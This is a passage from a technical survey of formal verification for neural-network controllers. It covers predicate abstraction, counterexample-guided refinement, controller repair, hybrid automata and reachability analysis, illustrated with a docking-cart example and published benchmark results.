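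Zhou and Tripakis also tried to run the undivided check with tools for neural networks, but they report that these tools could not handle an environment that adds the network's output to its input, as in x′ = x + 0.1a. This may be less of an obstacle now. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that Marabou can represent connections that skip layers as additional linear constraints, and adding an input to an output is such a connection. But an environment with random disturbances is still hard to encode as part of a network, because a network gives one output for each input.

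### What the method needs to know

In their 2023 review, Mazouni and colleagues consider policy predicate abstraction to have limited applicability. It needs a formal model of the environment and *white-box* access, meaning the verifier must know the network's weights and structure. At the time of the review's main example, users also had to supply the predicates, and most of the speedups worked only for ReLU networks.

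The method requires white-box access, so it is unavailable to anyone who can only query a controller, such as a customer whose supplier keeps the weights secret. The environment model may be a bigger obstacle, because engineers have to write down what every action can do in every state. This is easy for a sliding-tile puzzle and much harder for a vehicle in traffic. If the model omits a possible effect, such as a slip, the proof does not cover it.

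Other methods in the review relax one of these requirements but give weaker guarantees. Deep statistical model checking runs the network in simulation, so it needs no access to the weights. It requires a formal, executable model of the environment and produces a statistical estimate instead of a proof. ProVe, a tool based on interval analysis, needs the weights but no model of the environment. It checks how the network responds to given ranges of inputs, so it establishes only properties of single calls to the network.

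### Results from 2025 and 2026

The need for hand-supplied predicates was the first of these limitations to be removed. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) derived predicates automatically in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, and their method was the only one in their experiments that proved any policy safe. The need for white-box access and an environment model remains.

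Later work also addresses the reliability of the solver. When a solver returns "unsatisfiable", the algorithm leaves out the abstract transition being checked, so an error in the solver could hide a real collision. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* reduces this risk for single calls to a network. Its method first simplifies the network, then produces one proof that the simplified network has the required property and another that the simplification is valid. A separate program can check both proofs.

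Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026), in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extend the method to environments with known probabilities, such as the chance that a block falls onto the table. They calculate bounds on the highest probability of reaching an unsafe state, over all starting states and all the environment's possible choices, instead of proving that an unsafe state is unreachable. In a task with four blocks, this probability was between 0.25 and 0.27 for a network with two layers of 32 units, and the calculation took 33 seconds. For a network with layers of 64 units, the bounds were 0.17 and 0.19, but the calculation took about two hours.

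As in 2022, the networks had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units, and the limits were 12 hours and 4 GB. The method completed its analysis in 16 of 32 cases, and only two of those 16 involved layers of 64 units. All four Transport cases reached a limit with an upper bound of 1, which gives no assurance of safety. In 13 cases, a filter restricted the network to available actions. Such filters make training easier, but nine of those 13 cases reached a limit, compared with seven of the 19 without a filter.

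Five general-purpose probabilistic model checkers solved only one of the 32 cases, in 180 seconds, whereas the new method solved it in less than 80. The general tools have no special support for neural networks, and some required rounding the network's values. The result therefore shows how much the specialized solver matters, but it does not compare policy predicate abstraction with other methods designed for networks.

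In their July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues describe the tools for checking single decisions as the most mature and report that high computational demands still limit the verification of repeated decisions. The 2026 version of policy predicate abstraction requires every state variable to be a bounded integer, and its developers list continuous variables as future work. The method therefore cannot handle the original docking cart, whose distance is real-valued, although Marabou can already solve real-valued queries about a single decision.

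## Refining the predicates after a false alarm

A false alarm shows where a graph is too coarse, because it contains a path that no real run follows. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) uses this path to find new predicates automatically. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement*, described it for universal formulas and systems with finitely many states. The method repeats four steps:

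1. Build the graph from the current predicates and check the formula. If it is true, it is also true of the real system, and the loop ends.
2. If it is false, replay the counterexample on the real system. Take all starting states in the path's first group, compute their successors, keep those in the second group, and continue along the path.
3. If any states remain at the end of the path, the violation is real, and the loop ends.
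4. If none remain, the path breaks somewhere. Split the last group that the replay reached, so that this path disappears, and return to step 1.

The first predicates come from the conditions in the program and the formula. CEGAR then uses counterexamples to refine them, and it can add a single fact about a variable, which keeps the graph smaller. Robert Kurshan's earlier method also used counterexamples, but it could only restore a missing variable completely or leave it out.

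### Three false alarms

Suppose the docking cart starts between 8 and 10, and x must never fall below 2.6. The cart satisfies this requirement, because its first move takes it to between 5 and 6, its second to between 3.5 and 4, and its third to between 2.75 and 3, where the rule stops it.

The first graph uses the predicates x ≤ 3, from the rule, and x < 2.6, from the requirement. The solver also uses the bound x ≤ 10. The graph has a step from x > 3 to x < 2.6, because a cart at 3.1 moves to 2.55. In the replay, however, the starting distances from 8 to 10 lead to distances from 5 to 6, none of which is below 2.6, so the alarm is false.

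To find a new predicate, we work backwards from the violation. The next distance, 0.5x + 1, is below 2.6 exactly when x < 3.2. This condition is the *weakest precondition* of x < 2.6 for that move. Adding it separates the distances that lead straight to a violation from the rest, but two more false alarms follow:

| Alarm | Abstract path | Predicates added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x > 3, then x < 2.6 | x < 3.2 |
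| 2 | x ≥ 3.2, then 3 < x < 3.2, then x < 2.6 | x ≤ 4, x < 4.4 |
| 3 | x ≥ 4.4, then 4 < x < 4.4, then 3 < x < 3.2, then x < 2.6 | x ≤ 6, x < 6.8 |

Each alarm is one step longer than the one before, and each replay fails at the first move. After the third refinement, the starting distances lie in the group 6.8 ≤ x ≤ 10. The only path from this group goes through 4.4 ≤ x ≤ 6 and then 3.2 ≤ x ≤ 4 to 2.6 ≤ x ≤ 3, where the cart rests. No path reaches x < 2.6, so the proof succeeds. The seven predicates define eight groups, and the search visits four of them.

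If the cart could start anywhere above 3, the first alarm would be real. The replay would find the run from 3.1 to 2.55, and no choice of predicates could remove the alarm.

### Choosing where to split

When a replay breaks, the group to be split has up to three parts. In the first alarm, the replay reaches distances from 8 to 10, the step to the violation starts from distances between 3 and 3.2, and the remaining distances form the third part. A new predicate must separate the first part from the second, so any threshold from 3.2 to 8 would remove the alarm.

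Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes tractable when every state is in one of the first two parts, so their program counts the remaining states as part of the second. On the cart, this separates exactly the distances that the replay reaches from the others. The first alarm adds x < 8, the second adds x < 5 and x ≤ 6, and the third adds x < 3.5 and x ≤ 4. The proof again takes three alarms and five new predicates, although the groups differ.

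They tried the method on a multimedia processor from Fujitsu, whose description had about 350 variables and nearly 10,000 lines. Two leading model checkers of the time failed on it. The new program simplified 144 of the variables, refined its abstraction three times and found an error that nobody had noticed. This case shows that replaying counterexamples is useful even when the result is a bug instead of a proof.

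### Loops that never end

On a finite system the loop must end, because every refinement splits a group of states and a group with only one state cannot be split. If the system has infinitely many states, the loop may run forever.

Suppose a reversed cart doubles its distance from the point 2 with every move, so that x′ = 2x − 2. It starts at exactly 2, so it never moves. The requirement is that x never exceeds 10. The first group, x ≤ 10, contains 7, which leads to 12, so the checker raises a false alarm. Working backwards gives the predicate x > 6. The next alarms add x > 4, x > 3, x > 2.5, x > 2.25 and so on. Every threshold is above 2, so the group that contains 2 always contains slightly larger values of x, some of which lead out of the group.

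The single predicate x ≤ 2 would complete the proof, because a cart at 2 or less never moves above 2. The tool would find this predicate in the first round if it cut off the states that the replay reaches. Whether the loop ends can therefore depend on how the tool chooses its predicates. For some liveness properties, no finite set of predicates is enough, as with the cart that may start at any distance.

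Refinement always ends when it applies to the network instead of the state space. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges many of the network's neurons, then splits merged neurons after each false alarm. Finitely many splits restore the original network, which cannot cause a false alarm. If all those splits are needed, the final check may be as slow as it would have been without merging.

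### False alarms that come from the network

In policy predicate abstraction, a step requires that a move be possible and that the network select it. A path can therefore be a false alarm even though every move on it is possible, because the network would select differently in the states the run actually visits.

The second cart of the previous section, which moves between whole-number distances x, illustrates this. "Drive" lowers x by 2, "sprint" lowers it by 4, and the rule stops the cart at 3 or less. Suppose a retrained network gives drive the score ReLU(x) and sprint the score 4.5. The cart then sprints only at 4. It starts at 5 and must never come closer than 2. It is safe because it drives from 5 to 3 and stops.

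With the predicates x ≤ 3 and x < 2, the distances from 4 to 10 form one group. The graph has a sprint step from this group to x < 2 because the network selects a sprint at 4, which leads to 0. If we replay the path from 5 without the network, the sprint leads to 1, which also violates the requirement. This move is possible, but the network selects drive at 5, so the alarm is false. New predicates must separate 4 from 5 because the network selects different actions there.

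Vinzent and colleagues offer two ways to do this in their 2023 tool:

- *Witness splitting* compares the state in the replay with a "witness", a state in the same group where the network does choose the action. For each variable that differs, it adds a threshold at the witness's value. Here the witness is 4, and the new predicate is x > 4.
- *Concretization exclusion* isolates the state in the replay from all others. Here it adds x ≤ 4 and x ≥ 6, which leaves 5 alone in its group.

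Concretization exclusion completes this proof at once, since the group that contains only 5 leads only to 3. Witness splitting leaves 5 in a group with 6, and a cart at 6 would drive to 4 and then sprint. This causes a second false alarm, and the refinement that follows adds x > 5 and completes the proof. In larger systems witness splitting can do better, because isolating one state at a time, as concretization exclusion does, may require a very large number of predicates.

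Ideally, the new predicates would follow the network's *decision boundary*, which separates the states where it chooses a given action from those where it does not. Vinzent and colleagues leave an exact description of this boundary to future work and approximate it with thresholds on single variables. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead divides each abstract state into smaller regions until the network always or never chooses a given action in each region, or until the regions reach a size limit.

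### The 2023 tool and its results

The tool starts with no predicates. When it finds an abstract path to an unsafe state, it uses an SMT solver to look for a matching concrete path, ignoring the network. If there is none, it adds weakest preconditions to the predicates, as in the cart example. If there is one, the tool runs the network on each state of that path and compares the network's choices with the actions on the path.

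This test examines only one concrete path, so it may overlook another that the network would follow. An exact test would need a copy of the network for every step, the same requirement that made the bounded search in the previous section slow. Vinzent and colleagues prove that with the single-path test, the loop still eventually finds a real violation or proves safety, because every refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group and their systems have finitely many states.

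Two improvements save time within each round. The tool reuses information about steps from coarser graphs, since a step that was impossible between two abstract states is also impossible between their parts. It also searches first from the abstract states that differ from unsafe ones in the truth values of the fewest predicates. Without this ordering, the tool solved seven fewer cases.

The experiments used 27 networks for the 2022 Blocksworld, SlidingTiles and Transport problems, with the same time and memory limits. With witness splitting, the tool proved 14 networks safe, found violations in six, and ran out of time or memory on the other seven. The smallest proof, for four blocks and 16 units per layer, took under nine seconds and used 19 predicates over ten rounds. A proof for eight blocks with the same layer size took about eight hours and used 64 predicates. Vinzent and colleagues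 put the practical limit at around 80 predicates, although two SlidingTiles proofs used more than 120.

They compared the tool with six algorithms in nuXmv, a general model checker, after translating the networks into its input language. None of the six proved any network safe. They did better at finding violations:

| Case with a violation | 2023 tool, witness splitting | Fastest nuXmv algorithm |
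|---|---|---|
| SlidingTiles, ignoring costs, 16 units | 281 s | 17 s |
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks, with costs, 16 units | 169 s | 8 s |
| SlidingTiles, with costs, 16 units | 8,039 s | 811 s |
| Transport, 16 units | 1.3 s | 246 s |
| Transport, 32 units | 64 s | 1,500 s |
| Transport, 64 units | 1.4 s | 16 s |

All six violations were at most four steps long, which suits the bounded searches in nuXmv. The comparison is strong evidence that general refinement methods do not work well on networks encoded as ordinary constraints. It is weaker evidence about competing tools designed for networks, because the experiments included none.

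### Which variables influenced the decision

Witness splitting adds a threshold for every variable that differs between the two states, even if the network's decision does not depend on that variable. If the second cart also had a battery level that its network ignored, a threshold on the battery level could divide a group without separating different decisions.

In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues (2023) try to select only the variables that affect the network's choice. Starting from the witness, they let variables move part of the way towards the other state and use Marabou to test whether the choice can change. Variables that can all move together without changing it are irrelevant. They use a binary search to find approximately the smallest movement for which at least one variable is relevant, and add new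 predicates only for the relevant variables.

Several versions of the method were run on 18 networks, ten times each with different random seeds. Sixteen of the networks were solved by at least one version. Versions that tested for relevance were fastest on seven, versions that used every variable were fastest on five, and choosing only the variable to which the network was most sensitive was fastest on three. Choosing variables and thresholds at random was fastest on one.

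The selection reduced the number of predicates added because of the network. For one network with six blocks, it fell from 18 to 10 on average, but the total stayed at 38 because other false alarms required more predicates. The average number of rounds rose from 21 to 30. The researchers call the results "highly inconclusive" and suspect that the test problems are too small to show a benefit. Running times varied widely between seeds, so small differences between the versions mean little.

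### Counterexamples with branches

The replay in CEGAR assumes that a counterexample is a single path, possibly ending in a loop. This is enough for AG ¬collision and AF docked, but some other universal formulas need counterexamples that are trees. *Tree-like Counterexamples in Model Checking* (Clarke, Jha and colleagues, 2002) gives the general form of counterexamples to universal CTL formulas.

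The counterexample to AF AG steady, for example, is a main path with side branches. The section on CTL showed that this formula is false for a controller that may make one correction at any time. The main path is the endless run without a correction, and the side branches show that the correction can still be reached from each state on that run.

A counterexample with branches is harder to replay, because the replay must find one concrete state from which all the branches start. Each branch can match a real move even when no such state exists. For example, the formula AX far ∨ AX docked requires all next states to be far or all of them to be docked. It is true for the original cart at every distance from 3 to 10, because each distance has only one next distance, which is either far or docked. But on the graph of far, docked and collision, the formula is false in the abstract state far, which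 has steps to both far and docked. The first branch of the counterexample matches the move from 10 to 6 and the second matches the move from 4 to 3, but no single distance has both moves.

The original CEGAR method is complete only for universal formulas whose counterexamples are paths or loops. Formulas with E need larger counterexamples. Refuting EF docked, for example, requires showing that every possible run avoids docking, which may involve every reachable state. In her master's thesis, Shoham defines *annotated counterexamples* for all of CTL and derives them from a game used to check the formula. Her method refines the abstraction when three-valued model checking returns "unknown", and it keeps definite verdicts from earlier rounds so that only the undecided parts need more work.

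### Training the controller on abstract states

Refinement normally changes only the graph. An engineer who can still change the controller can instead train one that is easy to abstract.

*Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) divides the state space into boxes and trains a network that receives the bounds of a box instead of an exact state. The network therefore chooses the same action everywhere in a box, both in training and in use. The verifier looks up this action and calculates where it can lead from the box. This calculation needs no constraints for the network's units, so the network's size and activation function do not complicate it.

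The program then builds a graph of boxes and checks universal CTL formulas on it. If a formula fails, the program halves the boxes in the counterexample along the variables that the formula mentions, trains the network again and repeats the check. It does not test whether the counterexample is real, since retraining may remove either a false alarm or a genuine violation.

Using one action per box restricts the controller. Suppose a box covers 3 < x ≤ 4 and x must not fall below 2.6. The same move must be safe throughout the box, so it can be at most 0.4. The original network moves the cart by up to 1 in this range. Smaller boxes would allow longer moves at the upper end, but would also make the graph larger.

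Jin and colleagues tested the method on 16 combinations of network and property across six control problems, and all 16 passed. For comparison, they trained ordinary networks on the same tasks and analyzed them with Verisig 2.0, a tool that calculates which states a neural controller can reach. Verisig verified eight of the 16 combinations and was inconclusive on two, for which simulations showed real violations. It did not support the properties in the other six, so the difference in results partly reflects which properties each tool can handle.

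In the mountain-car task, checking that the car reaches its target took about 27 seconds with two layers of 16 units and 29 seconds with layers of 200. Verisig's time on the ordinary networks rose from 46 to 3,709 seconds, though it was faster on another problem. The method cannot certify a network already trained on exact states, because such a network may choose different actions for states in the same box.

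### Repairing a controller after a failed proof

Retraining can change decisions everywhere, including those that were already safe. Repair is meant to change only the decisions that prevent a proof. For example, if the docking cart may start anywhere above 3, it violates the limit of 2.6 only when it is between 3 and 3.2 and moves too far. Reducing the move to 0.4 in that range fixes the problem and leaves every other decision unchanged.

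In many systems, changing the controller's last decision before a failure would not prevent the failure. A car may approach an obstacle so fast that braking cannot avoid a crash, so the controller should have braked earlier. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a procedure called ReachECO, which applies to controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and choose one action for each.

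ReachECO works forwards to compute which states the controller can reach. When it finds an unsafe state, it searches for other actions just before the failure. If none works, it goes back one more step and searches for a safe continuation one step longer. It can also record *losing* states, from which no available action avoids a later violation, so that it doesn't have to explore them again.

Repairs for different failures can conflict when they require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver therefore searches for one assignment of actions that satisfies them all, preferring assignments close to the original controller. The procedure then adds the corrections as a patch. In the experiments, the controllers were trained networks that could be represented exactly as digital circuits, so the patch left all other cells unchanged.

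Any controller that ReachECO certifies is safe under the model of its environment, either for a fixed number of steps or forever. The procedure terminates under its stated assumptions, but it may return "unknown". It succeeds whenever some controller on the same cells can pass the verifier's approximate analysis, provided that it considers every action and the solver always finds an assignment when one exists. Trying every action is often too slow, so in practice the search covers only some actions.

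In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for runs of any length. With no prior knowledge of the losing states and full braking as the only repair action, this took about 19 seconds on average and changed roughly 13% of the cells. Given the exact losing set, ReachECO took about two seconds and changed 8% of the cells. A competing method that trained the controllers for another 200,000 steps produced none that was safe in every test. Retraining on the failures that a verifier found also led to certified controllers, but took 25 seconds and changed 97% of the cells.

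A second task, driving a car in two dimensions, shows why a repair does not prove that the original controller was dangerous. The controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and obtained a certificate. Simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the repair may have fixed rare failures or only avoided false alarms. Kresse and colleagues tested only systems with few variables. They name larger systems as the main remaining challenge, because verification and the search for repairs then require more computation.

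## Motion between the controller's decisions

So far the docking cart has moved in jumps, from 10 to 6 to 4 to 3. A real cart rolls through every distance in between, but its controller may read the distance x only once a second. A proof about the distances at those readings may not cover what happens between them, so the model has to include the cart's continuous motion.

### Hybrid automata

The usual model for such a system is a *hybrid automaton*, which combines a finite set of modes with differential equations. Suppose the cart's controller reads x once a second, and the network's output sets the speed v for the next second. A timer t measures the time since the last reading. A dot marks a rate of change, so ẋ = −v means the distance x falls by v per second.

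| Part | What it specifies | For the cart |
|---|---|---|
| modes | the different ways of moving | driving, stopped |
| flow | how the variables change within a mode | driving: ẋ = −v, v̇ = 0, ṫ = 1; stopped: nothing changes |
| invariant | when the system may stay in a mode | driving: t ≤ 1 |
| guard | when a switch may happen | keep driving: t = 1 and x > 3; stop: t = 1 and x ≤ 3 |
| jump | how a switch changes the variables | keep driving: v := ReLU(0.5x − 1), t := 0; stop: v := 0 |

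The cart starts at distance 10 and rolls at speed 4 for one second, then at speed 2 and then at speed 1. The distances at the readings are the same as before, but the automaton also describes the motion between readings.

### Predicate abstraction of a flow

In *Predicate Abstraction for Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, Alur, Dang and Ivančić apply predicate abstraction to hybrid automata with linear flows, which may include a bounded disturbance. They first published the method in *Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (2002). An abstract state consists of a mode and a truth value for each predicate, so m modes and k predicates allow up to m · 2^k abstract states.

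The test for a jump works like the earlier tests for a step. A flow is harder because it passes through infinitely many states. The verifier computes *slices*, the sets of states reachable from the group after times r, 2r, 3r and so on. It then encloses the slices in a larger set that also covers the times in between, and adds a step in the graph from the group to each group that this set overlaps.

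We can calculate the slices for a cart whose network sets the speed at every instant, so that ẋ = 1 − 0.5x while x is above 3. The cart's distance from x = 2 is multiplied by about 0.61 every second. A cart that starts in the outer band, 6 < x ≤ 10, is between 4.43 and 6.85 after one second and between 3.47 and 4.94 after two. The first slice overlaps the outer and middle bands, and the second overlaps the middle and inner bands. A single abstract step can therefore cover a long stretch of motion, during which several predicates change. The step has no fixed duration, so the CTL operator X no longer means "one reading later".

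With several variables, the path between two slices can curve. If a point moves around a circle, for example, the straight line between two of its positions misses the arc it follows, so a sound enclosure has to be wide enough to include the arc.

A flow step can last any length of time, so one step can replace two in a row within the same mode. Alur and colleagues therefore reject counterexamples that contain two in a row, which removes some false alarms. They also use the direction of the flow to rule out steps before computing any slices. For instance, the cart never rolls away from the wall, so no flow leads from docked to far.

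Older tools compute an enclosure of the reachable states, then an enclosure of what that set can reach, and so on, so the shapes can become very complicated. Predicate abstraction starts each calculation from a whole group of states, whose shape is simple, and can stop early once it finds a new step. In early experiments, Alur and colleagues found that this saved significant time and memory compared with one older tool, d/dt. Their case studies include a thermostat, two models of a cruise controller and a navigation problem. A follow-up paper, *Counter-Example Guided Predicate Abstraction of Hybrid Systems*, derives the predicates from false alarms.

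They also prove a limited form of completeness. If every run stays at least some fixed distance from the unsafe states, up to a given time and number of mode switches, then some set of predicates is enough to prove safety within those limits. Tiwari (2008), in *Abstractions for Hybrid Systems*, likewise constructs abstractions that are always sound but complete only under certain assumptions.

### When an exact finite graph exists

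No algorithm can determine for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach a given mode, because hybrid automata can carry out any computation. A program can do so with only two counters if it can add 1, subtract 1 and test for zero. A hybrid automaton can store each counter's value n as a variable x = 2⁻ⁿ. Halving x adds 1 to the counter, doubling x subtracts 1, and the counter is zero when x = 1. If each mode represents a line of the program, the automaton reaches the mode for the last line exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can determine for every program whether it halts.

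*Timed automata* avoid the problem by restricting both flows and jumps. Their continuous variables are clocks that all run at the same rate, jumps can only reset clocks to zero, and guards compare clocks with whole numbers. Once a clock exceeds the largest number in any guard, its exact value no longer matters. For the other clocks, only the whole parts and the order of the fractional parts affect what can happen next. The states therefore fall into finitely many groups, which form a graph on which every CTL formula has the same truth value as on the automaton.

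*Predicate Abstraction for Dense Real-Time Systems* builds such a graph from a finite set of predicates. Using the whole set usually takes too much computation, so the method starts with a few predicates and adds others after false alarms. Because the set is finite, the refinement eventually reaches an exact graph.

Exact finite graphs also exist for some richer flows if the jumps erase enough information, for example by resetting every variable regardless of its previous value. The cart does not qualify because x keeps its value when the speed changes. A system outside these classes may still have an exact graph, as the cart did when it moved in jumps, but nothing guarantees it. *Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) points out that even for linear flows, complete procedures exist only under strict conditions.

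### Events between two readings

Suppose a footpath crosses the cart's track between x = 7 and x = 8, and on_path is true while the cart is there. A cart that starts at x = 10 with speed 4 reaches the path after 0.5 seconds and leaves it after 0.75 seconds. The controller reads the positions 10, 6, 4 and 3, so on_path is false at every reading. A transition system with only these four states satisfies AG ¬on_path, although the cart drives across the path.

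This is worse than a false alarm, because a model that lacks some of the real behavior can produce a false proof.

Pruekprasert and Eberhart (2025), in *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)*, label each time interval instead of each instant. Every proposition gets one of four labels:

- A: true throughout the interval.
- Z: true at the start, then false until the end.
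- E: false at the start, then true until the end.
- N: false throughout.

In the cart's first second, "x > 8" gets the label Z. But on_path fits none of the four labels, because it is false, then true, then false again. Pruekprasert and Eberhart rule out such cases by assuming that no proposition changes twice within an interval. They also assume that no two propositions change in the same interval. They considered adding labels for double changes but found it unclear how to translate formulas soundly with them.

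The user therefore has to show that the intervals are short enough, for instance from a limit on the system's speed. The cart's speed is at most 4 and the path is 1 wide, so each crossing takes at least a quarter of a second. Intervals of a quarter of a second are short enough for on_path, even if the controller decides only once a second. The method then checks LTL formulas without the "next" operator, but it does not cover CTL.

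The alternative is to enclose all the states between two readings. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) do this in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*. They criticize an earlier analysis of an aircraft collision-avoidance system as not fully sound because it checked only separate instants. For the cart's first second, the enclosure is 6 ≤ x ≤ 10. It includes the footpath, so a checker would report the crossing.

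### Turning a network into a flow

Tools for hybrid automata accept differential equations but not neural networks. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) therefore translates the network into a hybrid automaton. The network has sigmoid units, which output σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a value between 0 and 1.

A differential equation can compute this function. If a unit's weighted input is k, let y start at 1/2 and follow

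ẏ = k · y · (1 − y)

for one unit of artificial time. The solution is σ(kt), so y ends at σ(k). For k = 2, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.88. All units in a layer can do this at once in a single mode, and a jump then forms the weighted inputs for the next layer. Meanwhile, the variables of the *plant*, the physical system under control, stand still. A network with L layers of N units becomes an automaton with L + 1 modes and 2N variables.

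Verisig's translation of the network is exact, so any error comes from the tool that encloses the flows. Combining the translated network with a model of the plant gives one hybrid automaton for the closed loop. Ivanov and colleagues used Verisig to prove that one network drives an underpowered car up a hill and that another steers a quadrotor to its goal without hitting obstacles. They also measured how long Verisig took to enclose a network's outputs, compared with a method that approximates each sigmoid by straight pieces. The other method was faster for small or shallow networks, but its time grew exponentially with the number of layers, while Verisig's grew linearly.

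Abate and colleagues use a neural network to simplify the plant. They train a ReLU network to approximate a nonlinear flow, and an SMT solver searches the whole region for a point where the error exceeds a chosen bound. If it finds one, they add the point to the training data, retrain the network and check again. Once the bound holds everywhere in the region, each combination of active and inactive units becomes a mode of a hybrid automaton, with a linear flow and a bounded disturbance. The automaton over-approximates the plant, so a safety proof for the automaton also holds for the plant. The number of modes has to stay small, because tools for hybrid automata can rarely handle more than about a hundred.

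### Following sets of states from reading to reading

Clavière and colleagues leave the network as it is and alternate between two calculations. They start with a box of plant states and a current command. A differential equation solver then computes one box for all the states during the next second and a tighter one for the states at the end of that second. An interval calculation through the network gives the commands the controller might choose next, and each of these starts a separate branch.

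With five commands, the number of branches could multiply by five at every reading. The program therefore merges the two closest boxes with the same command until at most five boxes remain. Merging keeps the running time manageable, but the merged box also contains states that were in neither original box.

The method was tested on a version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The controller has five networks, each with six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units, and the last command determines which network is used to choose the next command. The networks and the rules that select networks and commands form a hybrid controller of realistic complexity. A second aircraft enters sensor range 8,000 feet away and flies in a straight line. A collision is defined as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other.

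The researchers divided the starting states into 198,764 boxes and, where the proof failed, split the box up to twice. After about 12 days, the program had proved the system safe from 90.3% of the starting states. The remaining 9.7% may include real collisions, false alarms or both. Coverage was about 75% when the other aircraft approached from the front left or front right. Clavière and colleagues suggest handing control to a more robust controller in the unproved cases. The proof applies only if the other aircraft never turns.

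### How enclosure errors grow

An enclosure serves as the starting set for the next one, so errors can build up. Suppose the cart starts between 9.8 and 10, and we use interval arithmetic for x − u at each reading:

| Time | Enclosure | True distances |
|---|---|---|
| start | 9.8 to 10 | 9.8 to 10 |
| 1 second | 5.8 to 6.1 | 5.9 to 6 |
| 2 seconds | 3.75 to 4.2 | 3.95 to 4 |
| 3 seconds | 2.65 to 3.325 | 2.975 to 3 |

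With every step, the true range halves while the enclosure becomes 1.5 times as wide. After three seconds every cart has docked, but the enclosure still includes undocked distances.

In an abstract graph, a wider enclosure overlaps more groups and adds may transitions, which can make universal formulas such as AF docked fail. It can also remove must transitions. If every state has a successor and the enclosure of all successors fits inside one group, the graph has a must transition to that group. If the enclosure also overlaps a second group, it is no longer enough to establish that must transition, and formulas such as EF docked may become unknown.

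The graph adds a further error because each step can start from any state in the current group. Suppose the controller decides 100 times a second, and a grid divides the track into cells of length 0.5. The cart moves at most 0.04 between decisions, but from near the edge of a cell this is enough to enter the next one. The graph doesn't record where in the new cell the cart is, so the next step can cross another boundary. The graph therefore contains a path that crosses a cell every hundredth of a second, a speed of 50, although the real cart never exceeds 4.

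Deciding more often usually improves control, but it gives these errors more chances to accumulate. A better controller can therefore be harder to verify.

### Controllers that act continuously

In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) treat the network as if it acted at every instant, so they don't need to model a sequence of decisions. They divide the state space into cells and fit a linear formula to the network's output around each cell. Adding upper and lower error bounds to this formula gives an over-approximation of the network, if the bounds are correct. They then use a tool for differential equations to enclose the motion from each cell over a fixed time.

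The formula must be valid wherever the system goes during that time. Because this region is not known in advance, the program simulates some runs, draws a box around them and enlarges the box by a margin. If the computed enclosure extends outside the box, the program enlarges the box further and fits the formula again. The resulting steps between cells form a finite graph, so the analysis can cover runs of any length.

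The test case was an aircraft taxiing at 5 meters per second. A camera image shows its sideways position and heading, and a network estimates both. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle, so this is also a hybrid controller. To avoid reasoning about every possible image, the researchers used a second network that generates images from the aircraft's state. They divided the two state variables into 128 intervals each, which gives 16,384 cells, and measured the share of cells from which the aircraft provably stays on the runway:

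| Control decisions | Verified cells |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| continuous | 84% |

The figures support the explanation that errors accumulate with each decision, since the fixed-rate analysis fails completely at 100 decisions per second and the continuous one does not. But "verified" is too strong a word for the 84%, because the error bounds have not been fully proved. Two leading tools for neural networks could neither confirm nor refute the bounds for about 80% of the cells, even when one had 12 hours per query. They confirmed most of the rest and found a few bounds that were about 5% too tight. Widening all the bounds by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, but left a similar number of cells undecided. The fixed-rate figures rely on the same kind of bounds.

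A real controller also acts neither continuously nor at perfectly regular intervals. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues leave varying intervals to future work.

### Temporal properties beyond safety

Most of these methods prove only that a system avoids bad states. Proving that the cart eventually docks also requires ruling out false loops, such as the path that stays in "far" forever. *Deriving Liveness Properties of Hybrid Systems from Reachable Sets and Lyapunov-like Certificates* (Battista and Tonetta, 2025) proposes keeping the graph coarse and adding proven facts about the motion.

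One source of such facts is a *descent function*, a quantity that falls at more than some fixed rate while the system stays in certain modes. For the continuously controlled cart, x is a descent function because it falls by more than 0.5 per second in far, so the cart cannot stay in far forever. If we add this fact as an LTL formula, the endless path violates it and no longer counts as a counterexample. The three-state graph is then enough to prove that every run docks, without the extra bands. The fact has the same effect as a fairness assumption, except that the tool has proved it. It also holds for any starting distance, a case in which no finite set of predicates was enough.

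Other facts come from *barrier functions*, which show that the system cannot cross a boundary, from *Lyapunov-like functions*, which tend to zero along every run, and from enclosures of the reachable states. The method splits each run whenever a proposition changes, so even a brief event such as crossing the footpath gets its own interval. A model checker then tests whether the graph and the facts together imply the required LTL formula.

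Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri, in *VeriLHyS* (2026), turn the method into a tool for hybrid automata with polynomial flows. It returns either "true" or "unknown", so it cannot refute a formula. They describe ten benchmarks, including a bouncing ball, a spacecraft rendezvous, a vehicle drivetrain with ten continuous variables, and a car that has to overtake another without entering the area around it. The tool proved every listed property in at least one configuration, but the paper reports only successful cases, and the failures are on the project's website.

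The hardest benchmark was a navigation problem with four continuous variables and 25 modes, in which the system must keep returning to a given region. The proof used 222 LTL facts and 37 regions, 14 of which came from the user. It took 24,459 seconds (almost seven hours), and all but about nine minutes of that was spent on model checking, so the calculations about continuous motion were not the bottleneck.

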